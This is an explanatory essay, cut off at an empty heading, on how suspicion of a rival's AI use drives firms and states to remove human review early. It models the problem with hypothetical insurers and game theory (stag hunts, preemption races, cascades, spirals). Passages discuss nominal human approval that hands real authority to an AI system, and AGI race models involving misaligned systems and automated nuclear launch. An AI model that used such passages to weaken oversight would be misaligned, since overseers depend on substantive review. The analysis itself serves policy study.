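# Suspected AI use by rivals and the premature delegation of decisions to AI

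## What is premature delegation, and how can suspicion of a rival cause it?

An organisation delegates prematurely when it transfers decisions from people to an AI system earlier than it would choose to if it knew more about its rival or could make a binding agreement with that rival. A company or an armed force may believe that a competitor already lets AI make decisions, or soon will, and do the same before it has good grounds to trust its own system. It usually cannot check this belief, and its own move may give the competitor the same worry.

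Two hypothetical insurers, Alder and Birch, sell home and pet policies to the same customers. Each has an AI system that reads a claim, checks it against the policy and works out a payment, which staff review before any money goes out. Dropping the review would cut costs and get customers paid within hours. But neither firm yet knows how often its system mishandles unusual claims, and finding out will take more months of reviewed claims. Neither firm can observe how the other handles claims internally. Alder's managers know how fast Birch pays and what it advertises, but not whether a person there still reads the files.

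Insurers already differ on whether to automate claim decisions, sometimes within one group. In Germany, Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in 2025 and paid simple ones within a few hours, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In Australia, Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents that prepare a claim for spoiled food in under five minutes. A person then makes the payment decision.

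### Using AI and letting it decide

Adoption means starting to use a technology, whether or not it has any authority to decide. Delegation means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, decisions that people used to make. Headline figures on the spread of AI can fail to distinguish between the two. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader cites OECD data showing that 20.2% of firms in countries with available data used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. An insurer whose staff draft letters with a chatbot and an insurer whose AI system refuses claims would both count as users.

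Researchers on AI agents make roughly the same distinction. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds requirements for delegating well, including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, clear boundaries, and a way to establish trust. Alder could easily transfer authority without meeting any of these requirements.

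An insurer can hand over its claims decisions to AI in several stages. At the advice stage, the system makes a suggestion, and a claims handler works through the file and decides. Under human approval, the system produces a finished decision that takes effect only when a person accepts it. Under human supervision, decisions take effect automatically while someone watches and can step in. At the final stage, no person takes part in individual decisions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to the ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

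Labels for levels of autonomy can mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels, from "operator" to "observer". At the "approver" level, the agent contacts a person only when it fails, reaches a risky point or meets a condition that calls for approval. So Alder and Birch could both truthfully advertise human approval even if people at Alder look at every claim and people at Birch look at one in fifty.

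Even if a handler approves every claim decision, Birch may in effect have delegated those decisions to its AI system. Suppose the system ranks two hundred claims from "pay" to "refuse", and the handler has an afternoon to approve the list. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior learns how good the options are with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice of her own might turn out worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If Birch's handler learns enough to judge one file in ten, and the system has a usable recommendation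 for all of them, the system decides nine claims in ten, even though Birch has not changed its rules.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, whose private interests differ from their employer's. The arithmetic also works without such interests, as long as there is a gap in information. They list overload and urgency among the things that widen that gap, and a claims department faces both after a storm. Park argues in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) that an AI system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. Park adds that the software's vendor, by training the model, limits which recommendations the system can produce. An insurer that approves these recommendations without scrutiny is therefore partly delegating to the vendor.

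*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people who oversee automated systems stop paying close attention when they approve request after request. They also agree more readily with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. Long use erodes the skill that reviewers need, which would make delegation harder to undo. After a year of clicking "approve", Birch's handlers may no longer be able to judge claims well. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test, written for laboratories, in which approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Approval by the handler with the ranked list and one afternoon does not meet this test.

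### Too early by which measure?

A machine can be in charge without the delegation being premature. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), by military technology analyst Lauren Kahn, gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The essay also warns that people over-rely on automated systems even when there is contrary evidence. To call a transfer of decisions premature, one needs a date to compare it with, and two are useful.

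The informed date is the one an actor would choose if it knew what its rival was doing. The joint date is the one both rivals would choose if they could bind each other. In a made-up example, Alder would do best to drop its review in month 36 if Birch still reviews claims, and in month 18 if Birch has stopped. If the two firms could sign an enforceable agreement, both would wait until month 42. Alder's managers think the odds are about even that Birch has stopped, and they settle on month 24.

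If Birch was reviewing all along, Alder has moved eighteen months before the joint date. Twelve of those months come from false suspicion, since a better-informed Alder would have waited until month 36. The other six come from rivalry and would remain even if Alder had accurate information. If Birch really had stopped, Alder moved six months later than it would have with full knowledge, but still eighteen months before the joint date. Rivalry causes the losses that would remain even if every belief were true. False suspicion causes whatever Alder loses by missing the date it would have chosen with accurate information, through wrongly decided claims and lessons it did not wait to learn.

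Research on arms races uses an idea similar to the informed date. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a military build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If the state's circumstances call for a build-up, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war; otherwise, it leaves the state less secure than before. By the same reasoning, an insurer that delegates decisions to AI because its competitor really has done so may be making its best available choice, even if that choice looks worrying to outsiders.

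*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Its counterpart to the joint date is the date a planner would choose to maximise the two states' combined payoff. In the basic version of the model, both states deploy before that date even though neither is wrong about the other. The planner counts the damage from a failed system twice, once for each state, while a racing state compares leading with following and suffers the same disaster either way.

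Insurance differs on this point, because a faulty claims system at Birch mostly hurts Birch and its policyholders. The insurers' joint date is late instead because every customer Alder wins from Birch by paying faster is one Birch loses, so those gains cancel out for the pair while the harm from errors remains. The joint date also doesn't measure the public good, since policyholders who like having their money within hours might well want an earlier one.

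### From a signal to a decision, and back

Suspicion is an unverified belief, held with some probability, that a rival has delegated decisions to AI or is about to. It causes premature delegation only if each event in a chain leads to the next, and each of these links needs its own evidence.

It begins when Alder's managers see a sign that Birch may have delegated decisions to AI. Birch might start paying claims within hours, or advertise for AI engineers while its claims staff shrinks. An investigator would want to know what Alder's managers saw, when they saw it, and how well it distinguishes delegating decisions to AI from merely adopting it. Fast payment is weak evidence of delegation, since a claims handler with good tools can also be fast.

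The signal then has to change a belief. The best evidence of this is minutes, internal forecasts or survey answers from before the decision. Later explanations are weaker evidence, because "our competitors were doing it" is an easy excuse for a decision that went wrong. What the managers believed also matters. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of imitation into those where a firm follows others because they seem better informed and those where it follows to keep level with a rival. States may copy one another for the first reason too. An analysis from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes how governments that treat each other's build-ups as information can herd into an arms race that their own private evidence, taken together, would have given them reason to avoid.

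Whether Alder fears Birch or is learning from it, an outsider would see Alder follow Birch. One way to tell the two motives apart would be to watch how Alder responds to an insurer in a country where Alder sells nothing. If that insurer's experience influences Alder just as much, Alder is probably learning from other firms rather than fearing them.

Next, the belief has to change the decision. Alder might have dropped its review anyway, because of a staff shortage or a bad storm season. To show that the belief made the difference, we would have to compare what Alder did with what it would otherwise have done. The cleanest way to make that comparison is to tell randomly chosen firms about their competitors and leave the rest uninformed. Field experiments of this sort have so far mainly studied whether firms adopt AI, rather than whether they delegate decisions to it.

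Those three links are enough for one firm to delegate too early. The fourth link is a new signal, which Birch's managers receive when they notice that Alder's payments have sped up. If they read the change as delegation and delegate too, the result is a spiral, in which each side's precaution gives the other a reason to go further. Showing that a spiral occurred requires evidence from inside both firms, which is much harder to get than evidence that both moved at about the same time.

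### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

A firm can be uninformed about its rival in several ways. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three of them in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a study of how conflicts between states begin and persist.

Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's aims or capabilities. AI companies are constantly uncertain about each other's capabilities, because their best systems often run in-house before anyone outside sees them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms whose internal capabilities become observable only after a lag. Uncertainty about aims appears in nuclear policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that several states have given assurances about keeping launch decisions away from AI, but describes it as doubtful that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet "dead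 hand" system is a precedent for automating launches, which might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground.

Misperception is imperfect observation of what a rival has done. The Australian food claims show how easily it could arise. In 2025, Allianz said that payout decisions in the project "are never automated". In its 2026 account of the same kind of claim, it wrote that potential *rejections* go to experienced claims handlers. The practice may not have changed, but a competitor comparing the two descriptions could reasonably wonder whether a person still looks at the claims the system assesses as payable. Payment within a day is possible either way.

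In the basic model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky, a rival may mistake a peaceful act for an aggressive one, but never the reverse. That simplification fits AI poorly. A firm whose staff approve an AI's ranked list with little scrutiny looks, from outside, like a firm with careful human review, so a competitor can overlook actual delegation as easily as it can suspect delegation that isn't happening.

Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen of oneself or believes about oneself. Suppose Alder buys better software and pays claims faster, with people still reviewing every claim. Birch's managers wrongly conclude that Alder has dropped its review, and they drop theirs. When Alder's managers eventually find out, they don't realize that Birch was reacting to them, so they attribute the move to ambition and start to think that Birch will do anything to get ahead. Had they known about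 the misreading, they might have settled the matter by showing Birch's managers around the claims department. In formal models of spirals, it matters a great deal whether the side that was misread knows it.

### When the rival's choice matters

Suspicion of a rival can change what a firm does only if the firm's best choice depends on what the rival does. Game theorists call the option with the highest payoff, given the other side's choice, a best response. The payoffs for Alder below are illustrative and follow the pattern that Acemoglu and Wolitzky use for states choosing between restraint and aggression.

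| | Birch reviews claims | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder reviews claims** | 1 | −1 |
| **Alder delegates** | 0.5 | 0 |

Alder does better to review if Birch reviews (1 against 0.5) and to delegate if Birch delegates (0 against −1). Birch faces the same payoffs, so the two firms' decisions to delegate are strategic complements, meaning that delegating becomes more attractive to each firm when the other delegates. The game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes for the hare.

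Let *p* be the probability that Alder's managers assign to Birch having delegated. Reviewing gives Alder an expected payoff of 1 − 2*p*, and delegating gives 0.5 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one third. Alder therefore keeps its reviewers if its managers put the probability at 30% and dismisses them at 40%, even though its own system is the same in both cases.

Suspicion stops mattering if the payoff for delegating alone is 1.5 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the faster insurer takes most of the market. Each insurer then does better to delegate whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 when both could have had 1, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Proof that Birch still reviews every claim would not stop Alder from delegating; if anything, Alder would see a chance to get ahead. Suspicion also makes no difference when errors are so expensive that reviewing is better whatever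 the rival does. It could even discourage delegation. If machine refusals frighten customers, an insurer that promises a human decision gains when its rival delegates, so a suspicious Alder would keep its reviewers and advertise them.

Much therefore depends on which game the rivals are playing, and studies model it differently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky combine the two in a model where "normal" players have stag-hunt preferences, "bad" players always choose aggression, and nobody is sure which kind they face. Tan reports a result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that a race to general AI changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where mutual restraint is stable, once the expected harm from a misaligned system exceeds the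 advantage of being first. Blaming an early handover on suspicion therefore requires showing that the actor would have held back if it had been confident that its rival was holding back too.

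## How much does a suspected rival change the best time to delegate?

An insurer with no competitors to worry about may keep its reviewers because each claim they review teaches them more about the AI system, and the insurer can still drop the review next month. Economists call the gain from keeping a decision open the option value of waiting. A suspected rival brings the decision to delegate forward only if the rival threatens enough of that value.

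### What waiting is worth

Firms can take a long time to adopt technologies that turn out to be good. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a 1949 breakthrough in steelmaking. No major American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 the furnace accounted for 80% of US steel capacity.

*Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability* (Jensen, 1982) offers one explanation. In the model, as Hoppe presents it, a firm doesn't know whether a new technology will be profitable. It starts with some degree of confidence that it will, receives a good or bad signal in each period, and updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. A good signal multiplies the odds that the technology is profitable by a fixed factor, which is how many times likelier that signal is if the technology is profitable than if it isn't. A bad signal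 lowers the odds in the same way. Jensen proved that the firm's best policy is to wait until its confidence reaches a certain threshold and then adopt.

A made-up example illustrates how such a threshold arises for Alder. Its managers put the probability that the system is reliable at 0.7. Delegating now gains 10 if the system is reliable and loses 20 if it isn't, so the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Alder can instead test the system for some months first. If the system passes, Alder delegates and gains 8, and if it fails, Alder keeps its reviewers and gains nothing. Testing first therefore has an expected gain of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and the option value of waiting is the difference, 4.6.

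At confidence *p*, delegating now is worth 30*p* − 20 and testing first is worth 8*p*. Delegating has a positive expected value once *p* exceeds about 0.67, but it is better than testing first only once *p* exceeds about 0.91. Managers who check only for a positive expected value would delegate too soon at 0.7 even if Alder had no competitors, so an early handover is not by itself evidence of rivalry.

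A firm that follows Jensen's rule can still adopt a bad technology if it gets a run of misleading signals or starts out too optimistic. Hoppe also describes Jensen's later finding that firms better at gathering information should demand more confidence before adopting, because waiting is worth more to a firm that learns more while it waits. This tends to make them adopt later.

### What a suspected rival takes away

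Now suppose that Birch may already have delegated. If it has, and the technology is reliable, Alder loses a further 12 while it tests, because customers leave for Birch's faster service and don't come back. Birch uses much the same technology as Alder, so it gains no lead if the technology is unreliable. To keep the example simple, suppose also that delegating now is worth the same to Alder whether or not Birch has delegated.

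| | Reliable (0.7) | Unreliable (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate now** | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| **Test first, Birch still reviews** | 8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| **Test first, Birch has delegated** | −4 | 0 | −2.8 |

Let *q* be the probability that Alder's managers assign to Birch having delegated. Testing first is then worth 5.6 − 8.4*q*, which falls to 1, the value of delegating now, when *q* is about 0.55. As in the stag hunt, a change in belief changes the managers' best choice only if it crosses the threshold.

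If the managers believe that *q* is 0.6, testing looks worth only 0.56, less than the 1 they get by delegating, so they delegate. Suppose the evidence justified a probability of only 0.25. Testing was then worth 3.5, and Alder gave up 2.5 on average by delegating. That average combines a loss of 4.6 in the three cases out of four where Birch is still reviewing claims with a gain of 3.8 in the one where Birch has delegated. In that one case, Alder is better off for having delegated, even though its belief was poorly founded.

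The result depends heavily on the figure of 12 for the loss from lagging behind. If the loss were 20, a one-in-three chance that Birch had delegated would be enough for Alder to stop testing. If it were less than about 6.6, Alder should go on testing even if it were certain that Birch had delegated. Anyone who blames suspicion for an early handover therefore needs to estimate the loss that a few months' delay would have caused.

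### Racing to be first

When neither firm has moved, each must also consider when the other will. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two firms that can adopt a cost-saving technology whose price falls over time. Waiting makes adoption cheaper but gives up profits, and a firm that adopts alone takes business from the other. Each firm sets its adoption date in advance. As Hoppe explains, although the firms are identical, one then adopts early and the other late, and the early one does better.

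It is hard to see why the second firm would accept being second. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that respond to each other instead of committing to a date. Suppose that being first in month 30 is worth 9 to an insurer and being second is worth 4, whenever the leader moves. Each month earlier lowers the value of being first by 0.5, because the leader's system has had less testing. If Alder plans to delegate in month 30, Birch can do so in month 29 and get 8.5. Alder then prefers month 28. This continues back to month 20, when being first is also worth 4 and neither firm gains by going earlier. Because each firm fears being second, the leader delegates with ten fewer months of testing and ends up no better off than the follower.

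As in Tan's race between states, the loss comes from rivalry, not from false beliefs. But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms adopting late can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing only its own timing. Their result that pre-emption leaves both firms with equal payoffs doesn't extend in general to more than two firms.

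Rivalry can make firms adopt too early, and it can also make too many of them adopt. *Innovation Adoption and Welfare under Uncertainty* (Jensen, 1992) describes cases in which two firms both adopt an innovation that is likely to succeed, although their combined expected profit would be higher if only one did.

In a pure race for first place, Alder has a reason to hurry only if it suspects that Birch is about to delegate. If Birch has already delegated, first place is gone, and Alder may as well finish its tests. The loss of 12 in the earlier example grows out of lagging behind, so Alder can still limit it by catching up. The belief that a rival has already delegated is therefore a good explanation for haste in a market where customers keep leaving the slower firm, but a poor one where the whole prize goes to whoever is first.

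### Learning from a rival's decision

A firm may also follow a rival because it takes the rival's decision as evidence about the technology. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI investment by European firms, points out that even a monopolist could learn from other firms this way, although it faces no competitive pressure.

Suppose Birch tests its own system and would delegate with probability 0.8 if the technology is reliable and 0.4 if it isn't. When Alder discovers that Birch has delegated, Bayes' rule raises Alder's confidence from 0.7 to

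(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.82.

Delegating now is then worth 4.7 to Alder, up from 1. But Alder would still do better to test first if Birch's decision affected it only through what it learned, as would be the case if Birch were an insurer abroad with no customers in common. This is because 0.82 is below the threshold of 0.91. It would take three independent decisions of this kind to put Alder above the threshold.

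If Birch delegated only because it was afraid of Alder, it would have been just as likely to delegate to an unreliable system. Its decision is then no evidence of reliability, and Alder's confidence should stay at 0.7. Usually Alder can't tell which kind of rival it is facing. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch was frightened and would have delegated regardless, its confidence should rise only to 0.75. An insurer that mistakes a frightened rival for a well-informed one will raise its confidence to 0.82, even though neither firm has learned anything about the technology.

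Whole industries can go wrong in a similar way even without fear. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that people who reason correctly can ignore their own evidence because other people's earlier choices outweigh it. They called this an informational cascade.

In a hypothetical example, insurers decide one after another whether to delegate. Before any testing, the technology is as likely to be reliable as not. Each insurer runs a private test that is right two times in three, and sees earlier insurers' choices but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an insurer follows its own test.

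The first insurer gets a good result and delegates, and so does the second. The third can work out that both had good results, so even if its own test goes badly, the evidence favours delegating by two to one. It therefore delegates whatever its test shows. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is every insurer after it. With these numbers, the insurers settle on the wrong choice one time in five. If 21 insurers pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 6% of the time.

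Because a cascade can rest on very little evidence, a modest amount of public information, such as a published audit, can reverse it. A cascade that starts from fear has even less evidence behind it. If the first two insurers delegated because they suspected each other, and the others assume that those two had good test results, the others are relying on results that never existed. Cascades also need choices that others can see, or think they can see. Insurers are more likely to follow each other's announcements, or a vendor's sales pitch, than anything they have seen in a competitor's claims department.

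### Racing against a rival you can't see

The race back to month 20 depends on each firm seeing the other's progress. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) drops that assumption. In its main application, two firms improve an invention in secret, advances arrive at random, and the first to patent has an advantage. A firm knows nothing about its rival's progress except that the rival hasn't patented yet.

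In the model's equilibrium, each firm patents as soon as its invention meets a standard that falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably made little progress, so waiting carries little risk. Later, the rival is more likely to be close to patenting, so the firm accepts a weaker invention. An insurer in this position would accept a less reliable claims system in month 24 than in month 6, even though it has seen no new sign from its competitor.

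In this model, secrecy slows the race. When progress is public, each firm's fear of its rival makes it willing to stop at a lower standard, which frightens the other into accepting an even lower one. Standards immediately fall to a level that firms racing in secret would approach only after a long time. The fear is weaker when a firm can't tell whether its rival is close. Competition still does harm, because when a firm's own progress affects only its own payoff, both firms stop earlier than they would if they shared information and maximised their joint payoff.

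Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, go further by assuming that a researcher doesn't know whether there is an active rival. Researchers have ideas at random times, keep them secret, and choose how long to develop them before publishing. Whoever publishes second gets nothing. One of their examples is a software company deciding whether to launch now or keep looking for bugs. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher should keep working as long as another month would raise the idea's value by a larger percentage than the chance that a rival publishes in that month.

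This rule can produce large changes in timing. Suppose the value of a claims system grows in proportion to the months of testing, and each month's delay lowers the proceeds by 2%. With no rival, the best testing period is 50 months. If there is a 3% chance each month that an unseen rival moves and takes everything, the best period is 20 months, and at 8% it is 10. Using 8% instead of 3% therefore halves the testing, and nobody at Alder could verify which figure is right.

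On average, two close rivals thus race more slowly when they hide their progress than when they can watch each other. But a firm that imagines a rival still moves faster than it would if it thought it had none. This effect matters for false suspicion, because Alder may be racing against Birch when Birch has no plans to delegate.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested the effect of an unseen rival on structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They asked the scientists to imagine a project with some early results. A random half read that there was less than a 10% chance that another team was working on something very similar, and the others read that the chance was above 90%. Scientists who read that the chance was low planned to spend 17 months finishing the project, while those who read that it was high planned to spend 11. An index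 of six quality checks, such as repeating the main experiments, was 3.4% lower in the high-chance group.

Only 309 of just over 3,000 scientists completed the survey, and what people plan for an imaginary project may differ from what they do. But the experiment varied the belief that somebody else is working on the same thing, which is what a test of suspicion needs to vary. Hill and Stein also studied real protein structures. Scientists finished the most promising ones more than two months faster than the least promising, and at markedly lower quality. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which makes it less likely that quality fell simply because promising proteins were harder to work on.

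### What a rival's silence means

In the patent race, a long silence makes a rival more frightening, but it can also be a sign that the technology is unpromising. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, consider firms that are thinking about the same risky project. Each firm may privately discover that the project is bad and drop out, perhaps without telling anyone. A firm that is about to invest first therefore has to consider whether the others have already found that the project is bad. This problem, which the paper calls a winner's curse, gives firms a reason to wait for more evidence of their own. The less likely failures are to become public, the later the firms invest.

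Drug companies seem to think this way. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a study by Krieger, who found that a company becomes more likely to drop a drug project when it sees a rival abandon one that uses similar technology, even though it now has one fewer competitor.

Suppose Birch has finished its tests and Alder somehow knows that people there still review every claim. This should make Alder less afraid but also more careful, because Birch would have held back with probability 0.2 if the technology were reliable and 0.6 if it weren't. Alder's confidence in the technology's reliability should drop from 0.7 to about 0.44, and at that level delegating now would lose 6.9 on average.

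Silence may also mean that a rival is waiting for results. In *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026), investors in a research race learn the results of their attempts only after a lag. Unless the lag is very short, they alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks. A competitor that saw one of these breaks could easily mistake it for a withdrawal.

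A rival's progress is harder to infer with delegation than in a patent race because the final step can also be secret. A firm has to publish a patent to benefit from it, whereas an insurer can drop its review without telling anyone. Birch's silence could therefore mean that it is still testing, that it found a flaw and gave up, or that it delegated months ago. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models a situation closer to this one. Two players can pay for information before choosing between a safe action and a risky one, and neither sees what the other learns or does. More testing by one can make testing either more or less attractive to the other, depending on their initial beliefs, so we can't assume even the direction of the effect.

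### When suspicion is no reason to hurry

A firm that can easily learn from its rival's mistakes may want the rival to go first. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti in which the first adoption reveals to everyone how good the technology is, so each firm prefers to let another take the risk, and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts. In *The Fate of Inventions* (Baudry and Civel, 2018), users also put off adopting to learn from others, but the early lessons are unreliable because new inventions have problems at first.

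Suppose watching Birch would save Alder the cost of its own tests, raising its gain from a reliable system from 8 to 10, and Alder would lose only 1 by lagging behind. Testing first would then be worth 5.6 if Birch still reviews claims and 6.3 if it has delegated, so the more Alder suspects that Birch has delegated, the more patient it should be. But Alder can learn from Birch's mistakes only if it can see them. Customers complain when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim but rarely when it overpays. Birch's secrecy, which makes Alder suspicious, can also keep Alder from learning what went wrong.

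The best time to delegate also depends on how easily Alder can bring its reviewers back. If it would notice an unreliable system quickly and lose 3 before reversing course, instead of 20, delegating now would be worth 6.1. That beats testing first even with no rival, so Alder should delegate at once and treat the early months as the test. If the loss is 10, delegating now is worth 4, and a suspicion of only 0.19 is enough to make it better than testing first. Alder would then act on a weaker suspicion than if the loss were 20, but it would also lose less if the suspicion were false. Managers may overestimate how reversible the decision is, though, because reviewers' skills fade and some of them find other jobs.

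If customers who want a person to handle their claim would leave Birch for Alder, and they are worth 3 to Alder while it keeps its reviewers, testing first is worth 5.6 + 3*q* and no amount of suspicion makes immediate delegation the better choice. Reinganum's model has a milder version of this effect, in which the second firm to adopt gains less than the first but still gains enough to adopt eventually. If demand for human service were strong enough, the second firm might never adopt, and one insurer would offer faster claims while the other offered human service.

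## How can a small doubt about a rival lead both sides to delegate?

Alder's managers have so far overlooked how Birch's choice might depend on their own. Birch's managers are also guessing what Alder will do, and they know that Alder's managers have doubts about Birch. Birch might delegate because it fears that Alder will, so Alder has to consider Birch's fear as well as its ambition. Theorists of war have studied this problem since the 1950s, and in some of their models a very small doubt is enough to lead both sides to a choice that almost nobody wanted.

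### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling used a story to explain how two people who don't want a fight can end up in one. An armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether such fears could compound between two players who reason correctly and understand their predicament. He called this compounding a "multiplier" effect.

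The political scientist Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He used the stag hunt to show how this can keep states that all want peace from achieving it. A hunter who says aloud that he doubts the others makes them more likely to give up on the stag, which gives him a better reason to give up too.

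It isn't obvious why sensible hunters would let this happen, since they have nothing to fear if each knows that the others prefer the stag. Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because the people caught in them don't understand how spirals work. One of his examples is a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned that neither might. A board could make the same omission if it discussed automating before, after or at the same time as its competitor, but not the possibility that neither would automate.

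Errors were only part of Jervis's account, though. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of his 1978 article, the security dilemma gave the spiral model a rational foundation. Usage of the term "spiral model" still varies. A lecturer whose notes appear on MIT OpenCourseWare uses it only for conflicts sustained by misperception, and calls those that come from competition for security "tragic spirals".

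Managers who have read about spirals should be able to avoid them if spirals depend on errors. But if spirals can happen without errors, two well-advised boards could see exactly what was happening and still be unable to stop.

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) supports the second possibility. In its model of an arms race, each state is unsure whether the other is greedy or only wants security, and unsure what the other believes about it. When one state builds up its forces, the other justifiably becomes more suspicious, without any psychological bias.

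An invented example shows why. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch wants to dominate the market and will delegate no matter what. Otherwise Birch would like to keep its reviewers, but there is a 30% chance that it is frightened enough to delegate anyway. If Alder then finds out that Birch has delegated, the probability that Birch is ambitious rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27.

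Birch most likely delegated only because it was afraid. But Alder's managers should still raise their estimate that Birch is ambitious above 10%, because an ambitious firm is more likely to delegate than one that may or may not be afraid. If they knew that Birch was bound to be afraid, its decision would not be evidence of ambition, and 10% would still be the right figure. How much Alder should infer from Birch's decision therefore depends on how well Alder understands what Birch thinks of Alder.

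### Rivals of two kinds

The simplest version of the spiral has only two kinds of player, the "normal" and "bad" ones of Acemoglu and Wolitzky. A bad firm always delegates. A normal firm has the payoffs of Alder's stag hunt (1 if both review, 0 if both delegate), with *g* for delegating alone and −*l* for reviewing alone. Let *b* be the probability that the other firm is bad. If normal firms hold back, reviewing is worth (1 − *b*) − *bl* and delegating is worth (1 − *b*)*g*. A normal firm should therefore keep its reviewers only if

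*b* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

With Alder's figures, *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the threshold is again one third, but it now applies to Alder's doubt about what kind of firm Birch is rather than about what Birch has done. It also assumes that a normal Birch would hold back. That assumption can fail, because two normal firms with no doubts about each other's character will still both delegate if each expects the other to. A doubt of less than one third therefore makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

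The threshold depends heavily on *l*, the harm from being the only one to hold back. A doubt of just over 11% is enough to rule out restraint if *l* is 4, but it takes 67% if *l* is 0.25. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve without food today goes after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. Similarly, an insurer that could drop its review within a week and win its customers back would have little need to guess what its competitor was doing.

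Restraint also requires trust on both sides. Suppose Birch's managers are certain that Alder is normal, while Alder's managers put the chance that Birch is bad at 40%, and everybody knows this. Alder delegates. Birch's managers expect this and delegate too, even though they never doubted Alder's intentions.

A much smaller doubt can do damage if the firms sometimes misread each other. In a second version of the game, Alder moves first and Birch responds to what it thinks Alder did. Say that Birch starts with only a 5% suspicion that Alder is bad, and that it mistakes careful review for delegation one time in ten. When Birch sees what looks like delegation, its suspicion should jump to

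0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.34,

which is just over a third, so Birch delegates. If Birch never misread anything, moving in turn would actually make peace easier. Alder could show restraint, a normal Birch would answer with restraint, and Alder would be willing to take that chance until its own doubt about Birch reached 50%. Once Birch misreads restraint a quarter of the time, Alder's threshold is back to one third.

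Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the players meet repeatedly, taking turns to go first. If both sides always know when one has misread the other, two normal players eventually learn that they can trust each other. If only the side that made the mistake knows what it saw, one misreading can start a long period of conflict, which may become permanent or may end and later recur. Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that tragic spirals between states that only want security are a small share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such spirals can be common in repeated play, even when misreadings are very rare.

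Their players care only about the present round, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A firm that expected to compete with the same rival for ten years might put up with a few bad months to show that it could be trusted.

### Rivals that differ by degrees

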